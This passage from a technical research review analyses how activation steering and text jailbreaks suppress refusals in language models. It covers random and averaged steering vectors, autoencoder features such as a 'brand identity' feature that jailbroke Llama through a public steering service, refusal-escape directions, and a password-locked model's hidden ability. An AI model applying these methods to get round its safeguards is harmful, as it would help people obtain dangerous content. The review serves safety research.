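The results also suggest how much information a map based on KL divergence could lose by ignoring the sign of a perturbation. Making a compliant opening more likely often makes a refusal less likely, so the gradients for the two may point in roughly opposite directions. Yet in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the two kinds of vector had success rates of 74% and 28%.

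### Random steering at different strengths

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, also tested random vectors but varied their length. They used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 models, among others, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They added a vector at one layer to nearly every token of the prompt and the reply. Its length was a fixed multiple of the average activation length at that layer.

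Their main measure is an average over many vectors and requests, so it does not show how well an attacker could do by finding the best layer for each request. The tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and, in most cases, 1,000 vectors. A language model judged the replies and had to label incoherent or repetitive text safe, even if it mentioned something harmful. People checked a sample of 100 Llama-3.1-8B replies that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed on 94. Gibberish therefore cannot explain much of the measured compliance.

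The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from September 2025, used long vectors and reported that random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The revised abstract gives a range of 1% to 13%. The revised version tested shorter vectors, which probably explains part of the drop. The table shows how far each vector would turn an activation of average length if the two were perpendicular.

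| Test | Vector length relative to the activation | Rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, first version | 2.0 | 63° | 17% average compliance |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first version | 1.5 | 56° | 10% average compliance |
| Llama-3.1-8B, revised version | 0.75 | 37° | 387 of 1,000 vectors worked on at least five requests |
| Qwen2.5-7B, revised version | 0.5 | 27° | 313 of 1,000 vectors worked on at least five requests |

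The revised figures imply average compliance of at least 1.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. These rates are much lower than the worst-layer rates Gu's team reported. Averaging explains part of the difference, and the requests and judges also differed.

The smaller rotations are still large, but they are below the 40° at which GPT-2 Small began to respond. Plateaus may be narrower in these newer models, or small effects may build up because the vector alters so many tokens. Some requests may also lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering, so almost any disturbance can move them across it.

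Lengthening the vector improves the attack only up to a point. In a first-version test on one harmful request, compliance in Falcon3-7B peaked at 4% when the vector was as long as the average activation. Llama-3-8B reached 8% at twice that length. Past a certain length, the replies became incoherent and the judge counted them as safe. Steering worked best in the early and middle layers and had much less effect in later ones.

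Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, many of which represented harmless concepts. In the revised version of the paper, 817 of these features could jailbreak the model, and the most effective one worked on 35 of the 100 requests. In the first version, the researchers described such features as more dangerous than random vectors by 2 to 4 percentage points, but in the revised abstract they call the potential for harm "comparable". An interpretable direction therefore gave an attacker little or no advantage over a random one, at least on average.

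A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, even within the same category of harm, so developers could not identify all the dangerous features by testing each one on a few requests. The feature that worked on 35 requests represented "brand identity", a concept that a safety review would probably approve.

### Combining random vectors

Individual random vectors generalise poorly, but an average of several can work much better. Korznikov and colleagues took random vectors that had each jailbroken a model on the same request, averaged them and tested the averaged vector on the other 99 requests. Across the models, it raised compliance to about four times the rate for random steering.

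The gains varied greatly across models. In Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. In Llama-3.1-70B, it reached 50.4%, about double the rate for random vectors. In Qwen2.5-32B, the combined vector did worse than random steering. The researchers chose a steering strength that worked well on the original request, so these rates measure a deliberate attack rather than the risk from ordinary steering.

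A small shared component could explain how averaging turns weak vectors into a strong one. Suppose each successful vector has a cosine similarity c with some useful direction and is otherwise random. The average of N such vectors has a cosine similarity with that direction of

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/N)

When c is small, this is about √N times c. Averaging 16 vectors would raise a similarity of 0.03 to about 0.12, because their unrelated parts would partly cancel. A single vector could then succeed mainly through effects specific to one request, while the average would depend more on what the vectors had in common. This would explain why individual vectors generalise poorly even though the combined one works.

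Korznikov and colleagues doubt that simple alignment with the refusal direction explains their results, though this direction, with its sign reversed, is an obvious candidate for the shared component. They found a mean cosine similarity of only 0.027 between the refusal direction and the 30 most effective autoencoder features. For the seven most effective, the values ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, about what random directions would give in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

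This is good evidence that individual features can stop a refusal without overlapping much with the averaged refusal direction. That direction could still play a role in the combined attack, because averaging can make a tiny overlap several times larger. A more direct test would be to measure the combined vector's similarity to the refusal direction, remove its component along that direction, and repeat the attack. The low similarities also fit the earlier result from Li and colleagues, where removing the overlap undid little of the damage.

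The combined attack also requires less access than most attacks on hidden activations. The attacker must be able to add vectors and read the replies, but does not need the model's weights or gradients. Korznikov and colleagues got this access through a public service from Goodfire, which they used to steer Llama-3.1-8B. With the service's default settings, the "brand identity" feature led the model to comply with several harmful requests, though some replies began with a disclaimer and others presented the harmful material as fiction. A developer who offers steering to customers can therefore expose a model to this kind of attack even if its weights stay private.

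## Whether the most sensitive directions are the ones attacks use

Some of the most sensitive directions stop refusals, but high sensitivity alone is a poor guide to which ones will, because a direction can change much of a model's output without changing whether the model refuses. When Mack searched for vectors that strongly changed a chat model's later activations on a harmful request, only a few of them stopped the model from refusing.

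### A worked example

Suppose an activation has three numbers and affects three outputs, which are the topic of the reply, its style, and how strongly the model leans towards refusing. The Jacobian gives the effect of each number on each output:

| Output | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Style | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Each row is the gradient of one output, so the direction that changes refusal most lies along the last row, whose length is √(0.3² + 0.4² + 1.2²) = 1.3. A push of length one along this direction, about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92), moves refusal by 1.3. It also moves the topic by 0.69 and the style by 0.62, so the total change in the outputs is 1.60.

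The direction that changes the outputs most overall is the top singular vector of the Jacobian, about (0.998, 0.029, 0.049). A push of the same length along this direction produces a total change of 3.02, but nearly all of it is in the topic, and refusal moves by only 0.37. To move refusal by 1.3 this way, an attacker would need a push 3.5 times as long, which would move the topic by more than 10.

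In this example, the least sensitive direction overall, about (−0.04, −0.17, 0.99), is much more useful to the attacker. It changes the outputs by only 1.16 in total, but it changes refusal by 1.10, three times as much as the most sensitive direction does.

The result depends on how much weight the map gives to each output. If refusal counted ten times as much, its row would be (3, 4, 12), and the most sensitive direction overall would nearly match the direction that changes refusal most. In a map based on KL divergence, the model's probabilities set these weights, so the choice between refusing and answering counts for little when the model is almost certain to refuse. The two directions should therefore be closer on borderline requests than on requests the model firmly refuses.

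### Keeping the harmful meaning fixed

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* defines refusal-escape directions, which weaken refusal without changing how the model interprets the harmful request. These directions are defined on input embeddings, so each one is a pattern of changes across all the tokens in the prompt.

Let J be the Jacobian from these embeddings to the model's final activations, and let y be a direction in the final activations that points from refusing towards answering. The gradient Jᵀy is then the change to the embeddings that moves the model towards answering fastest. Let U be the set of directions that affect how the model reads the harmful request. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of the gradient after removing its component in U:

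R = Jᵀy − (the part of Jᵀy in U)

If the topic output in the worked example represents the model's reading of the request, U is the first axis. Removing the first coordinate from the refusal row leaves (0, 0.4, 1.2). A push of length one along this direction moves refusal by 1.26 without changing the topic output, so the attacker loses only 3% of the effect. If the refusal row had been (1.2, 0.4, 0.3) instead, removing the first coordinate would have left (0, 0.4, 0.3) and cut the effect from 1.3 to 0.5. The more refusal depends on the model's reading of the request, the less an attacker can change refusal without changing that reading.

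In an ideally aligned model, refusal would depend only on the harmful meaning, so R would be zero. The researchers treat a non-zero R as the structural weakness behind jailbreaks. They prove that among small changes that preserve the meaning, only the part along R affects refusal. This follows almost directly from the definition of R as the gradient of the refusal signal within those meaning-preserving changes.

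Almost any model is likely to have some refusal-escape direction. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per embedding has 81,920 input dimensions. If only a few of them affect how the model reads the request, R is zero only if the gradient lies exactly within that small subspace. The size of R is therefore more important than whether it is zero. The researchers also derive a conditional trade-off between making R exactly zero and keeping the model useful, but they accept that making R small may be enough in practice.

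Refusal-escape directions are therefore defined by how sensitive refusal is to them, with an added condition on meaning. The definition does not rank them by their effect on the output as a whole. It also covers only very small changes, so an attacker following R would have to recalculate R along the way.

### Where refusal-escape directions come from

The researchers trace where R comes from by following the gradient backwards through the model's layers to the input. At each layer, they work out which activation changes result from the input changes in U. They then split the gradient into a part within the harm-related subspace formed by these activation changes and a part outside it.

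Some of R may already be present at the end of the network. If y does not lie entirely within the harm-related subspace of the final activations, the part outside is the "terminal source". It represents a way to affect refusal that bypasses the model's reading of the request. More can appear on the way back, when a layer turns some of the harm-related part of the gradient into something outside the subspace. This is a "leakage source". If Rₜ is the part outside the subspace before layer t, Jₜ is the layer's Jacobian and Bₜ is its leakage, then

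Rₜ = Bₜ + Jₜᵀ Rₜ₊₁

Applying this equation repeatedly gives R at the input as an exact sum of contributions.

Suppose a one-layer network has two-dimensional activations and a Jacobian with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The first axis is the harm-related one at both the input and the output, and y is (0.8, 0.6). The terminal source, (0, 0.6), reaches the input unchanged. The harm-related part, (0.8, 0), becomes (0.8, 0.4) at the input, so 0.4 leaks into the second axis. The refusal-escape direction is therefore (0, 1.0), with 0.6 from the terminal source and 0.4 from leakage.

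In a transformer, the researchers further divide the leakage among normalisation, attention, the feed-forward steps and the additions to the residual stream. These contributions can have opposite signs. If the leakage in the small example had been −0.6, it would have cancelled the terminal source and R would have been zero.

### How much the experiments show

The researchers studied five text attacks on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered.

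They turned each pair into a gradual change by lining up the tokens that the two prompts shared and filling any gaps with embeddings made entirely of zeros. They then moved in a straight line from the original embeddings to those of the jailbreak. At four points where the refusal signal was changing, they calculated how much of the change R accounted for:

ratio = (δ · R) / (δ · g)

Here δ is the overall change in the embeddings and g is the gradient Jᵀy at that point. The ratio was close to 1 across all the models and attacks. The researchers conclude that refusal-escape directions account for most of the shift from refusing to answering.

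However, much of this result follows from how they chose U. They used a single direction u, which was the gradient at the original prompt before they added any zeros. Their reason was that refusal at that point should depend mainly on the request's harmful meaning. If u has length one, then R = g − (g · u)u, and the ratio becomes

ratio = 1 − (g · u)(δ · u) / (δ · g)

Three of the attacks, GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves natural-looking prompts) and GPTFuzzer (which mutates jailbreak templates), keep the original request and add text around it. The original tokens stay the same, so δ is zero at their positions. u is zero at the positions of the added tokens because the original prompt had nothing there. The product δ · u is therefore zero and the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the model does. This applies to 1,500 of the 2,500 pairs, apart from any in which the added text changed how the request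 was split into tokens.

The other two attacks provide some evidence. TAP uses a language model to search for better versions of a request, while ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it in an invented scenario. Their ratios were also close to 1, even though both attacks can change the original tokens, which could have brought the ratios well below 1. Most of the change in refusal therefore did not come from moving along the original gradient. But these attacks also add tokens, and changes at the added positions cannot lower the ratio.

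Even a ratio of 1 does not show that the harmful meaning stayed the same. The direction u is the one that most changed refusal at the original prompt, and the researchers only assume that it also represents meaning. A separate test of how the model interpreted each intermediate prompt would be more convincing.

The choice of y causes a similar problem. The researchers took the difference between the next-token scores for the jailbreak and for the original prompt, and mapped it back to the final activations. If h and h′ are the final activations for the original and the jailbreak, and W is the unembedding matrix, then before rescaling

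(h′ − h) · y = ‖W(h′ − h)‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the model always appears to move towards "answering" overall. A failed jailbreak or a harmless rewrite would pass the same test. In future work, the researchers propose comparing successful jailbreaks with both, and testing whether suppressing R makes attacks fail.

Their finding about the terminal source is less circular. In every model and for every attack, its contribution pointed towards answering more consistently than the other sources' contributions did. They interpret this as evidence of a side channel that affects refusal independently of how the model interprets the request. But when U is a single direction, most of y is likely to fall outside it. If the angle between y and the corresponding direction in the final activations is 80°, the part outside has 98% of y's length. A larger terminal source may then mean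 only that a single direction is not enough to represent how a model recognises harm.

The researchers also looked for the earliest point on the path at which the model stopped refusing. This was often within the first 5% of the path in the two Qwen3 models, and typically between 20% and 60% of the way along it in the Llama and Gemma models. A very small change in the right direction seems able to stop refusals, at least in Qwen3.

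But 5% of the path is not necessarily a small change to the model. An added token's embedding starts at zero, and the first normalisation step divides it by approximately its own size. If the full embedding has a root mean square of r, then at a fraction t of the path its root mean square after this step is about

tr / √(t²r² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With r = 0.02 and ε = 0.000001, an embedding at 5% of its full length already has 71% of its full size after normalisation. This would not by itself explain why Llama and Gemma changed later, but it makes the distance along the path a poor measure of how much the model's computation has changed. Normalisation is also unusually sensitive near zero, which could make R look larger as soon as the researchers add the empty positions.

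Another concern is that the researchers counted any reply as a successful jailbreak unless a safety classifier labeled it a refusal. Embeddings partway between two prompts may produce nonsense, which is also not a refusal. The early successes therefore show when the model stopped refusing, but it may not yet have been giving useful answers.

### How strongly the Jacobian carries a safety direction

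Another way to connect the two kinds of sensitivity is to take a direction related to safety and measure how strongly it affects the output in general. Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, did this for four small model families. In each layer, the safety direction d was the difference between average activations for 313 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Mosafer then averaged the Jacobian J over 100 passages from Wikipedia and calculated

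amplification = ‖WJd‖ / median ‖WJv‖

where v stands for 64 random directions of the same length as d. A value of 2 means that the safety direction changes the next-token scores twice as much as a typical random direction. The table gives the highest value in any layer for the base version of each model and for the released version trained to follow instructions. It also shows how often the base version refused harmful requests.

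| Model | Refusals by base version | Peak, base version | Peak, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0% | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 2% | 2.58 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5% | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 1.70 | 1.35 |

All the peaks are above 1, so the safety direction has more effect than a typical random direction in at least one layer. It may still be far from the most sensitive direction. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 2% to 17% of the activation's width. If all the sensitivity were spread equally over 2% of directions, each would have about √(1/0.02) ≈ 7 times the average gain. At 17%, each would have about 2.4 times the average. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Wang's team weighted the output by token probabilities, but it suggests that a peak of 1.35 to 2.79 is moderate.

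The uniformly random directions are also a weak baseline, because the safety direction is a difference between real activations. Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 that such differences affect the output more than uniformly random directions do, even when they represent no particular concept. Some of the amplification could therefore come from this general property rather than from anything specific to safety.

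The base version of SmolLM2-135M refused none of the harmful requests, yet amplification along its safety direction had almost the same peak as in the instruction-trained version. In the other three families, the peak was lower after instruction training. Amplification therefore seems to reflect a difference between harmful and safe prompts that exists before refusal training, such as their vocabulary or subject matter.

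Mosafer also tested whether layers with high amplification better separated harmful prompts from safe ones. The test used the Jacobian to translate each activation into likely output words, then measured how well the number of safety-related words distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Across layers, the correlation between amplification and this separation was between 0.11 and 0.29 in three of the instruction-trained models, −0.03 in the fourth, and between −0.06 and 0.18 in the base models.

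These correlations could arise even if amplification had no causal role, so Mosafer steered the activations along the safety direction and repeated the measurement. In layer 16 of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the separation score (0.5 is chance) was 0.787 without steering. Steering towards the safe prompts raised it to 0.807, and steering towards the harmful ones lowered it to 0.761. Across layers, the effect of steering correlated with amplification at −0.47 in this model and −0.07 in its base version. Mosafer concludes that the amplification profile is descriptive, not causal.

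However, the test could miss a high-amplification direction that strongly affects the output. If steering adds the same vector to harmful and safe prompts, and the readout is roughly linear, both groups' scores move by about the same amount and the separation between them hardly changes. The test also measured recognition of danger, not refusal, so it does not show whether steering in these layers would jailbreak the model.

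Mosafer's results are therefore mainly about overall sensitivity. They show that a direction separating harmful from safe prompts can be somewhat more sensitive than average on ordinary text, but not that the direction controls refusal or that an attacker would use it.

### Searches that know nothing about refusal

MELBO searches only for vectors that strongly change later activations, and a person then checks how they affect the model's replies. In the original post, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack trained 32 such vectors in Qwen-14B-Chat, all orthogonal to one another. The only training prompt was a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses.

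Most of the vectors led the model only to reword its refusal. Of the four exceptions Mack describes, two produced instructions for making a bomb in a game, either Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft, and two produced real-world advice. By this count, two of the 32 vectors, or about 6%, did what an attacker would want, or 13% if the fictional answers are included.

The Minecraft vector shows why the condition on meaning matters. When Mack asked the steered model how to tame a cat, it explained how to tame one in Minecraft. The vector had changed how the model understood questions in general, and the original refusal disappeared because the model now read the request as harmless. This direction is highly sensitive and stops a refusal, but it isn't a refusal-escape direction.

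The two real-world vectors also worked on other requests for weapons, although the model's answers tended to drift into fantasy with one and into talk of simulations with the other until Mack asked for practical advice. Mack then tried subtracting the vectors. Subtracting a large multiple of one made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes, saying these were dangerous. That vector acted much like a refusal direction, since it could both stop refusals and cause them. Subtracting the other had a weaker effect. The model still tried to answer the question about the pie, but declined the one about shoes, claiming not to know how.

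These are impressions from a few conversations, without a judge or a success rate over a large set of requests. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the refusal, so the search seems to do better than chance, but Mack does not report how often this happened. One commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* points out that the vectors may push activations into states that never occur normally. The vectors would then show how someone can make the network behave, not how it works without interference. Another commenter is more hopeful that the behaviours are natural, because the search does not target any specific one.

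### Comparing local and finite searches

Mack's follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, tests more directly whether sensitive directions affect refusal, and whether the size of the perturbation matters. Mack trained sets of 512 vectors for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on 2 to 16 harmful requests from AdvBench. During the search, Mack added each vector to the residual stream at layer 10 and measured its effect at layer 20. Mack repeated the experiment with ten random selections of requests.

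One version of the search used the singular vectors of the exact Jacobian, together with their negatives. Another used second derivatives, which describe how the effect of a push starts to bend as it grows. The most successful version used finite pushes of length R. It looked for pairs of directions, v at layer 10 and u at layer 20, that gave a large value of

u · Δ(Rv)

where Δ(Rv) is the average change at layer 20 after adding Rv at layer 10. For a given v, the best u points along the change itself, and the value is then simply the length of that change. This is almost the same quantity that the original MELBO search maximises.

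To compare the methods, Mack steered the model with each vector and subtracted the score of the word "Sorry" from that of "Sure". Mack then tested the vector with the highest average on 32 requests on 100 others. The finite search gave the best results for every number of training requests. The exact Jacobian came last, behind the second-derivative method and a faster approximation that projected the layer-20 activations onto 32 random directions before taking the Jacobian.

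Mack attributes the poor result to the requirement that singular vectors be at right angles to one another, while the model's features may overlap. Suppose a model has two equally strong features whose directions are 60° apart, and each affects a different output. The top singular vector, which is the most sensitive direction in the local map, lies halfway between them and so mixes the two features. If one feature controls refusal and the other controls the language of the reply, pushing along this vector will change both.

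The result favours finite maps over local ones for finding refusal directions. It is weaker evidence that sensitive directions usually affect refusal, because Mack reports the best of 512 vectors, chosen by a refusal score. This selection needed labels, although the search did not. Comparing the chosen vector with the best of 512 random vectors of the same length would help, since many random vectors also stopped some refusals in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

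The search had no labels, but its training requests still provided information about refusal, because refusing a harmful request and answering it are among the most different replies possible. In a different kind of result, Mack's best vector raised a mathematics model's accuracy from 3% to 23%. The model had been trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. Sensitive directions seem to depend heavily on which replies the prompts make possible, so a map based on ordinary web text could miss the directions that matter for refusal.

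Mack estimates that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has more than 200 linearly independent directions that make it treat harmful requests as harmless, but calls the evidence suggestive. Linear independence is a weak requirement, since it means only that no vector in the set is a linear combination of the others. The 200 vectors could each contain a small amount of the same refusal direction and otherwise differ. Even if they were all at right angles to one another, each could have a cosine similarity of up to 1/√200, or about 0.07, with that direction. The figure is therefore a count of ways to stop a refusal, not of separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues applied a stricter test and found refusal cones with no more than five dimensions.

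Mack reports that the finite search also had a 62% success rate on a version of Mistral-7B defended with circuit breaking. In the 64-layer Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, vectors trained on a single request generalised to other requests, even though the search covered only layers 10 to 20. Sensitive directions that stop refusals therefore also exist in a larger model and a defended one, but these results again describe only selected vectors.

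### The missing comparison

The experiments answer different versions of the question, and none of them ranks the same directions by both overall sensitivity and effect on refusal:

| Evidence | Overall sensitivity | Effect on refusal | Directions that attacks use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* | Not ranked | Local effect, with a condition on meaning | Text attacks, but partly true by construction |
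| Mosafer | One safety direction compared with random ones | Not tested by steering | Not tested |
| Original MELBO search | Used to find vectors | Judged from a few conversations | Two of 32 vectors gave real-world answers |
| *Deep causal transcoding* | Used to find vectors | Scored on 100 requests | Best vector selected from 512 |
| Steering vectors and their overlap with refusal | Not ranked | Attack success measured | Vectors not designed as attacks |
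| Gradient attacks by Gu and colleagues | Probe based on the original reply | Attack success measured | Compared with random vectors |

Gu's team came close to testing directly whether attacks use the most sensitive directions. Their vectors computed from a refusal text mostly did worse than random ones, but the published formula likely has a sign error, which makes the result hard to interpret. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured sensitivity more carefully, but they used short pieces of web text instead of harmful requests.

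A direct comparison would use one model, one layer and one set of harmful requests. Researchers would push the activations along many directions, using the same several lengths for each, and record the KL divergence and the change in the probability of refusing. The directions would include those from a sensitivity map, the averaged refusal direction and vectors that an attack had found independently. Differences between unrelated real activations would serve as controls. A judge would have to check that the replies answered the original request, so that directions like the Minecraft vector did not count as successes.

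The comparison would show where the attack vectors fall in the overall ranking. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of its squared length within any eight-dimensional subspace. If an attack vector had 5% within the subspace spanned by the eight most sensitive directions, it would be at about 25 times the chance level, although 95% of its squared length would still lie elsewhere.

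That 5% could still cause most of the change in the output. If the sensitive directions had eigenvalues 1,000 times larger than the rest, they would account for about 98% of the KL divergence under the local approximation. But they might change only the topic or style, as in the worked example, without causing the jailbreak. To find out whether they caused it, researchers would have to remove the sensitive component from the attack vector, restore the vector to its original length and repeat the attack.

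## Whether a text prompt can reach the states that activation attacks create

An attacker who can only send text to a model can change its activations only through the prompt. A sensitivity map is relevant to this attacker only if some prompt can push the activations far enough along the sensitive directions. Mishra and colleagues prove that a prompt will almost never reproduce a steered activation exactly. But a jailbreak doesn't need an exact copy, and studies of successful text jailbreaks suggest that wording can weaken refusal along some of the directions that steering uses.

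### Why no prompt reproduces a steered activation

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts and far more long ones, but the set of all prompts is still countable, meaning that one could in principle list them one by one. Each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and token position. Activation space is continuous, so this countable set of activations takes up none of its volume. A steering vector moves an activation away from the point its prompt produced, and the result is extremely unlikely to match another prompt's activation exactly.

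A proof needs more than this, because both the activations and the steering vector usually depend on the model's weights. Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. They treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the weights. If the model's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. In the same way, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. This gives three results:

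- A random steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces.
- The same is true of a vector computed as a difference of two averages, like the refusal direction.
- An attacker can choose a vector that forces a match with some prompt at one token, but the activations at the next token will almost surely differ.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries roughly 17 bits, so there are more 2,000-token prompts than possible activations at the last token. Some of these prompts must therefore share an activation, which could not happen with exact arithmetic. This means the theorem does not strictly apply to a model running on a real computer, though it doesn't mean that any of these prompts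 matches a steered activation. Mishra and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work.

### Two searches for a matching prompt

The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusal and one that gave the model an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each.

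The first search used an algorithm called SipIt, which reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered every prompt from normal activations, where the distance to the correct token was close to zero. With steered activations, it failed at the first position for every model and prompt because even the nearest token was far away. When the researchers made it accept the nearest tokens anyway, it mostly reconstructed the original prompt, and the model gave its normal reply.

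SipIt's failed search is weak evidence about prompts in general. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. The steering also changed the activation of the first token, which a text attacker can alter only by choosing a different first token. The search therefore failed after comparing the steered activation with one candidate per vocabulary entry, before trying any combination of tokens.

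The second search allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues placed between 1 and 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the real one, a method known as many-shot jailbreaking. They measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones. The distance was smallest with no examples. In Llama, the distance grew as they added examples, even though the model refused less often with 32 or 64. In the other two models, the distance stayed flat or rose slightly. They conclude that many-shot prompts and steering stop refusals by different means.

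The distances do not settle this, because they include changes unrelated to refusal. Suppose an activation has one number for context and one for refusal. It is (0, 3) normally, (0, 0) after steering and (4, 0) after a long series of examples. The examples remove the refusal signal as completely as steering does, but the activation they produce is four units from the steered one, while the normal activation is only three units from it.

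The researchers also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. In one sample with 64 examples, Llama answered a request for a hacking program by describing a social media program to promote a secure network. Some of these apparent jailbreaks may therefore have been harmless misreadings, which we would not expect to resemble steering.

### How close a prompt has to get

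Mishra and colleagues' proof covers activations, and different activations can lead to the same behaviour, so it does not establish their claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". According to the theorem, even adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would create a state that no prompt produces, yet the model's replies would almost certainly be the same. In one of their experiments, they showed Llama a steered reply and told it to copy the text. It did so word for word, although its activations still differed from the steered ones.

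*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of a prompt in the same terms as steering. If h is the activation of a reply token after the original prompt, and h′ is its activation after an added instruction, then

h′ = h + Δ

where Δ depends on the instruction, the original prompt and the reply so far. A prompt can therefore act like a steering vector that changes from token to token. To imitate a particular steering vector's effect on refusal, Δ has to move the activation across the same boundary between refusing and answering, but it need not equal the vector.

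Activation plateaus make it easier for a text prompt to reproduce the effect of an activation attack, because every activation on a plateau leads to nearly the same output. The prompt only has to land anywhere on the right plateau, rather than match the steered activation exactly. However, researchers have mostly found plateaus around activations from real text. A steered activation may lie in a region that no prompt comes near, and the model's behaviour there could be unlike anything a prompt produces. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can get to steered activations.

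The researchers did compare steering with a simple text attack, which forces the model's reply to begin with a compliant word. Across six models and 572 harmful requests, the text attack stopped refusals 77% to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% for steering. In a version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, the text attack never worked, but steering succeeded 91% of the time. Success under steering is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular text attack will work. The rates are unreliable because the researchers again counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. By this measure, Qwen complied with 56% of the requests even without an attack.

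### Where jailbreak prompts move the activations

The activations of successful jailbreak prompts give more direct evidence. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) recorded Vicuna-7B's last-token activations on 32,507 prompts, which included harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks from seven attack methods. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside the cluster formed by plain harmful requests. The shift away from this cluster began in the early layers and was largest in the early and middle layers.

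Gao and colleagues then added random vectors of increasing length to the activations of harmful requests. Without an added vector, Vicuna refused more than 99% of the requests. Refusals became less common as the vectors grew longer, with a sharp drop over a narrow range of lengths, from 10 to 20 units at the first layer. The pattern resembles a plateau, but in refusal rather than in the output as a whole. In later layers, the drop occurred at longer vector lengths, which the researchers interpret as a wider safety boundary. However, activations usually grow longer with depth, so the same relative change would also require a longer vector.

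The idea of a boundary was tested with a defence that pulls unusually large or small activation coordinates back towards their average. This moved the jailbreak activations into the harmful cluster. In Vicuna-7B, refusals rose from 4% to 100% for prompts made with GCG, but only from 6% to 44% for AutoDAN and from 30% to 76% for PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite requests. Leaving the cluster may therefore help a jailbreak succeed, but the model can still comply after the activations are moved back inside it.

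### Whether jailbreaks share a direction

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the directions in which different jailbreaks move activations, using 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each effective type, they averaged the differences between the activations at the end of the request with and without the jailbreak. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the resulting vectors had mean cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66.

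They then subtracted each vector while the model processed prompts that had all jailbroken it without steering, including prompts of other types. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. They also computed a harmfulness direction, in much the same way as the averaged refusal direction, and removed it from the jailbreak vectors. The last column of the table shows the results after this removal.

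| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT-7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |

Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that weakening the model's internal representation of harmfulness is a large part of it in most models. The steering results alone do not establish this, because a strong enough push towards refusal would stop every kind of jailbreak, whatever its mechanism. The steering vectors also damaged other behaviour, lowering Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 points.

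Two other results give better support. Adding the vectors made models answer harmful requests much more often than adding random ones did. The vectors were also much less similar to two controls, one for happiness and one for requests translated into Italian. But neither control tests whether the similarity comes partly from wrapping a short request in long instructions, as many of the jailbreaks do. Harmless requests wrapped in similar instructions would be a better control.

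In every model tested except MPT-7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed fairly strongly away from the harmfulness direction. These prompts therefore moved activations partly along a direction that someone with white-box access could use in a steering attack to stop refusals. But the size of this movement did not predict which jailbreaks worked best.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found less in common between attacks. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the last token's activation whether each attempt would succeed. On familiar attack methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and more than 80% accurate in three. When the researchers left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn, average accuracy on the missing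 method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe.

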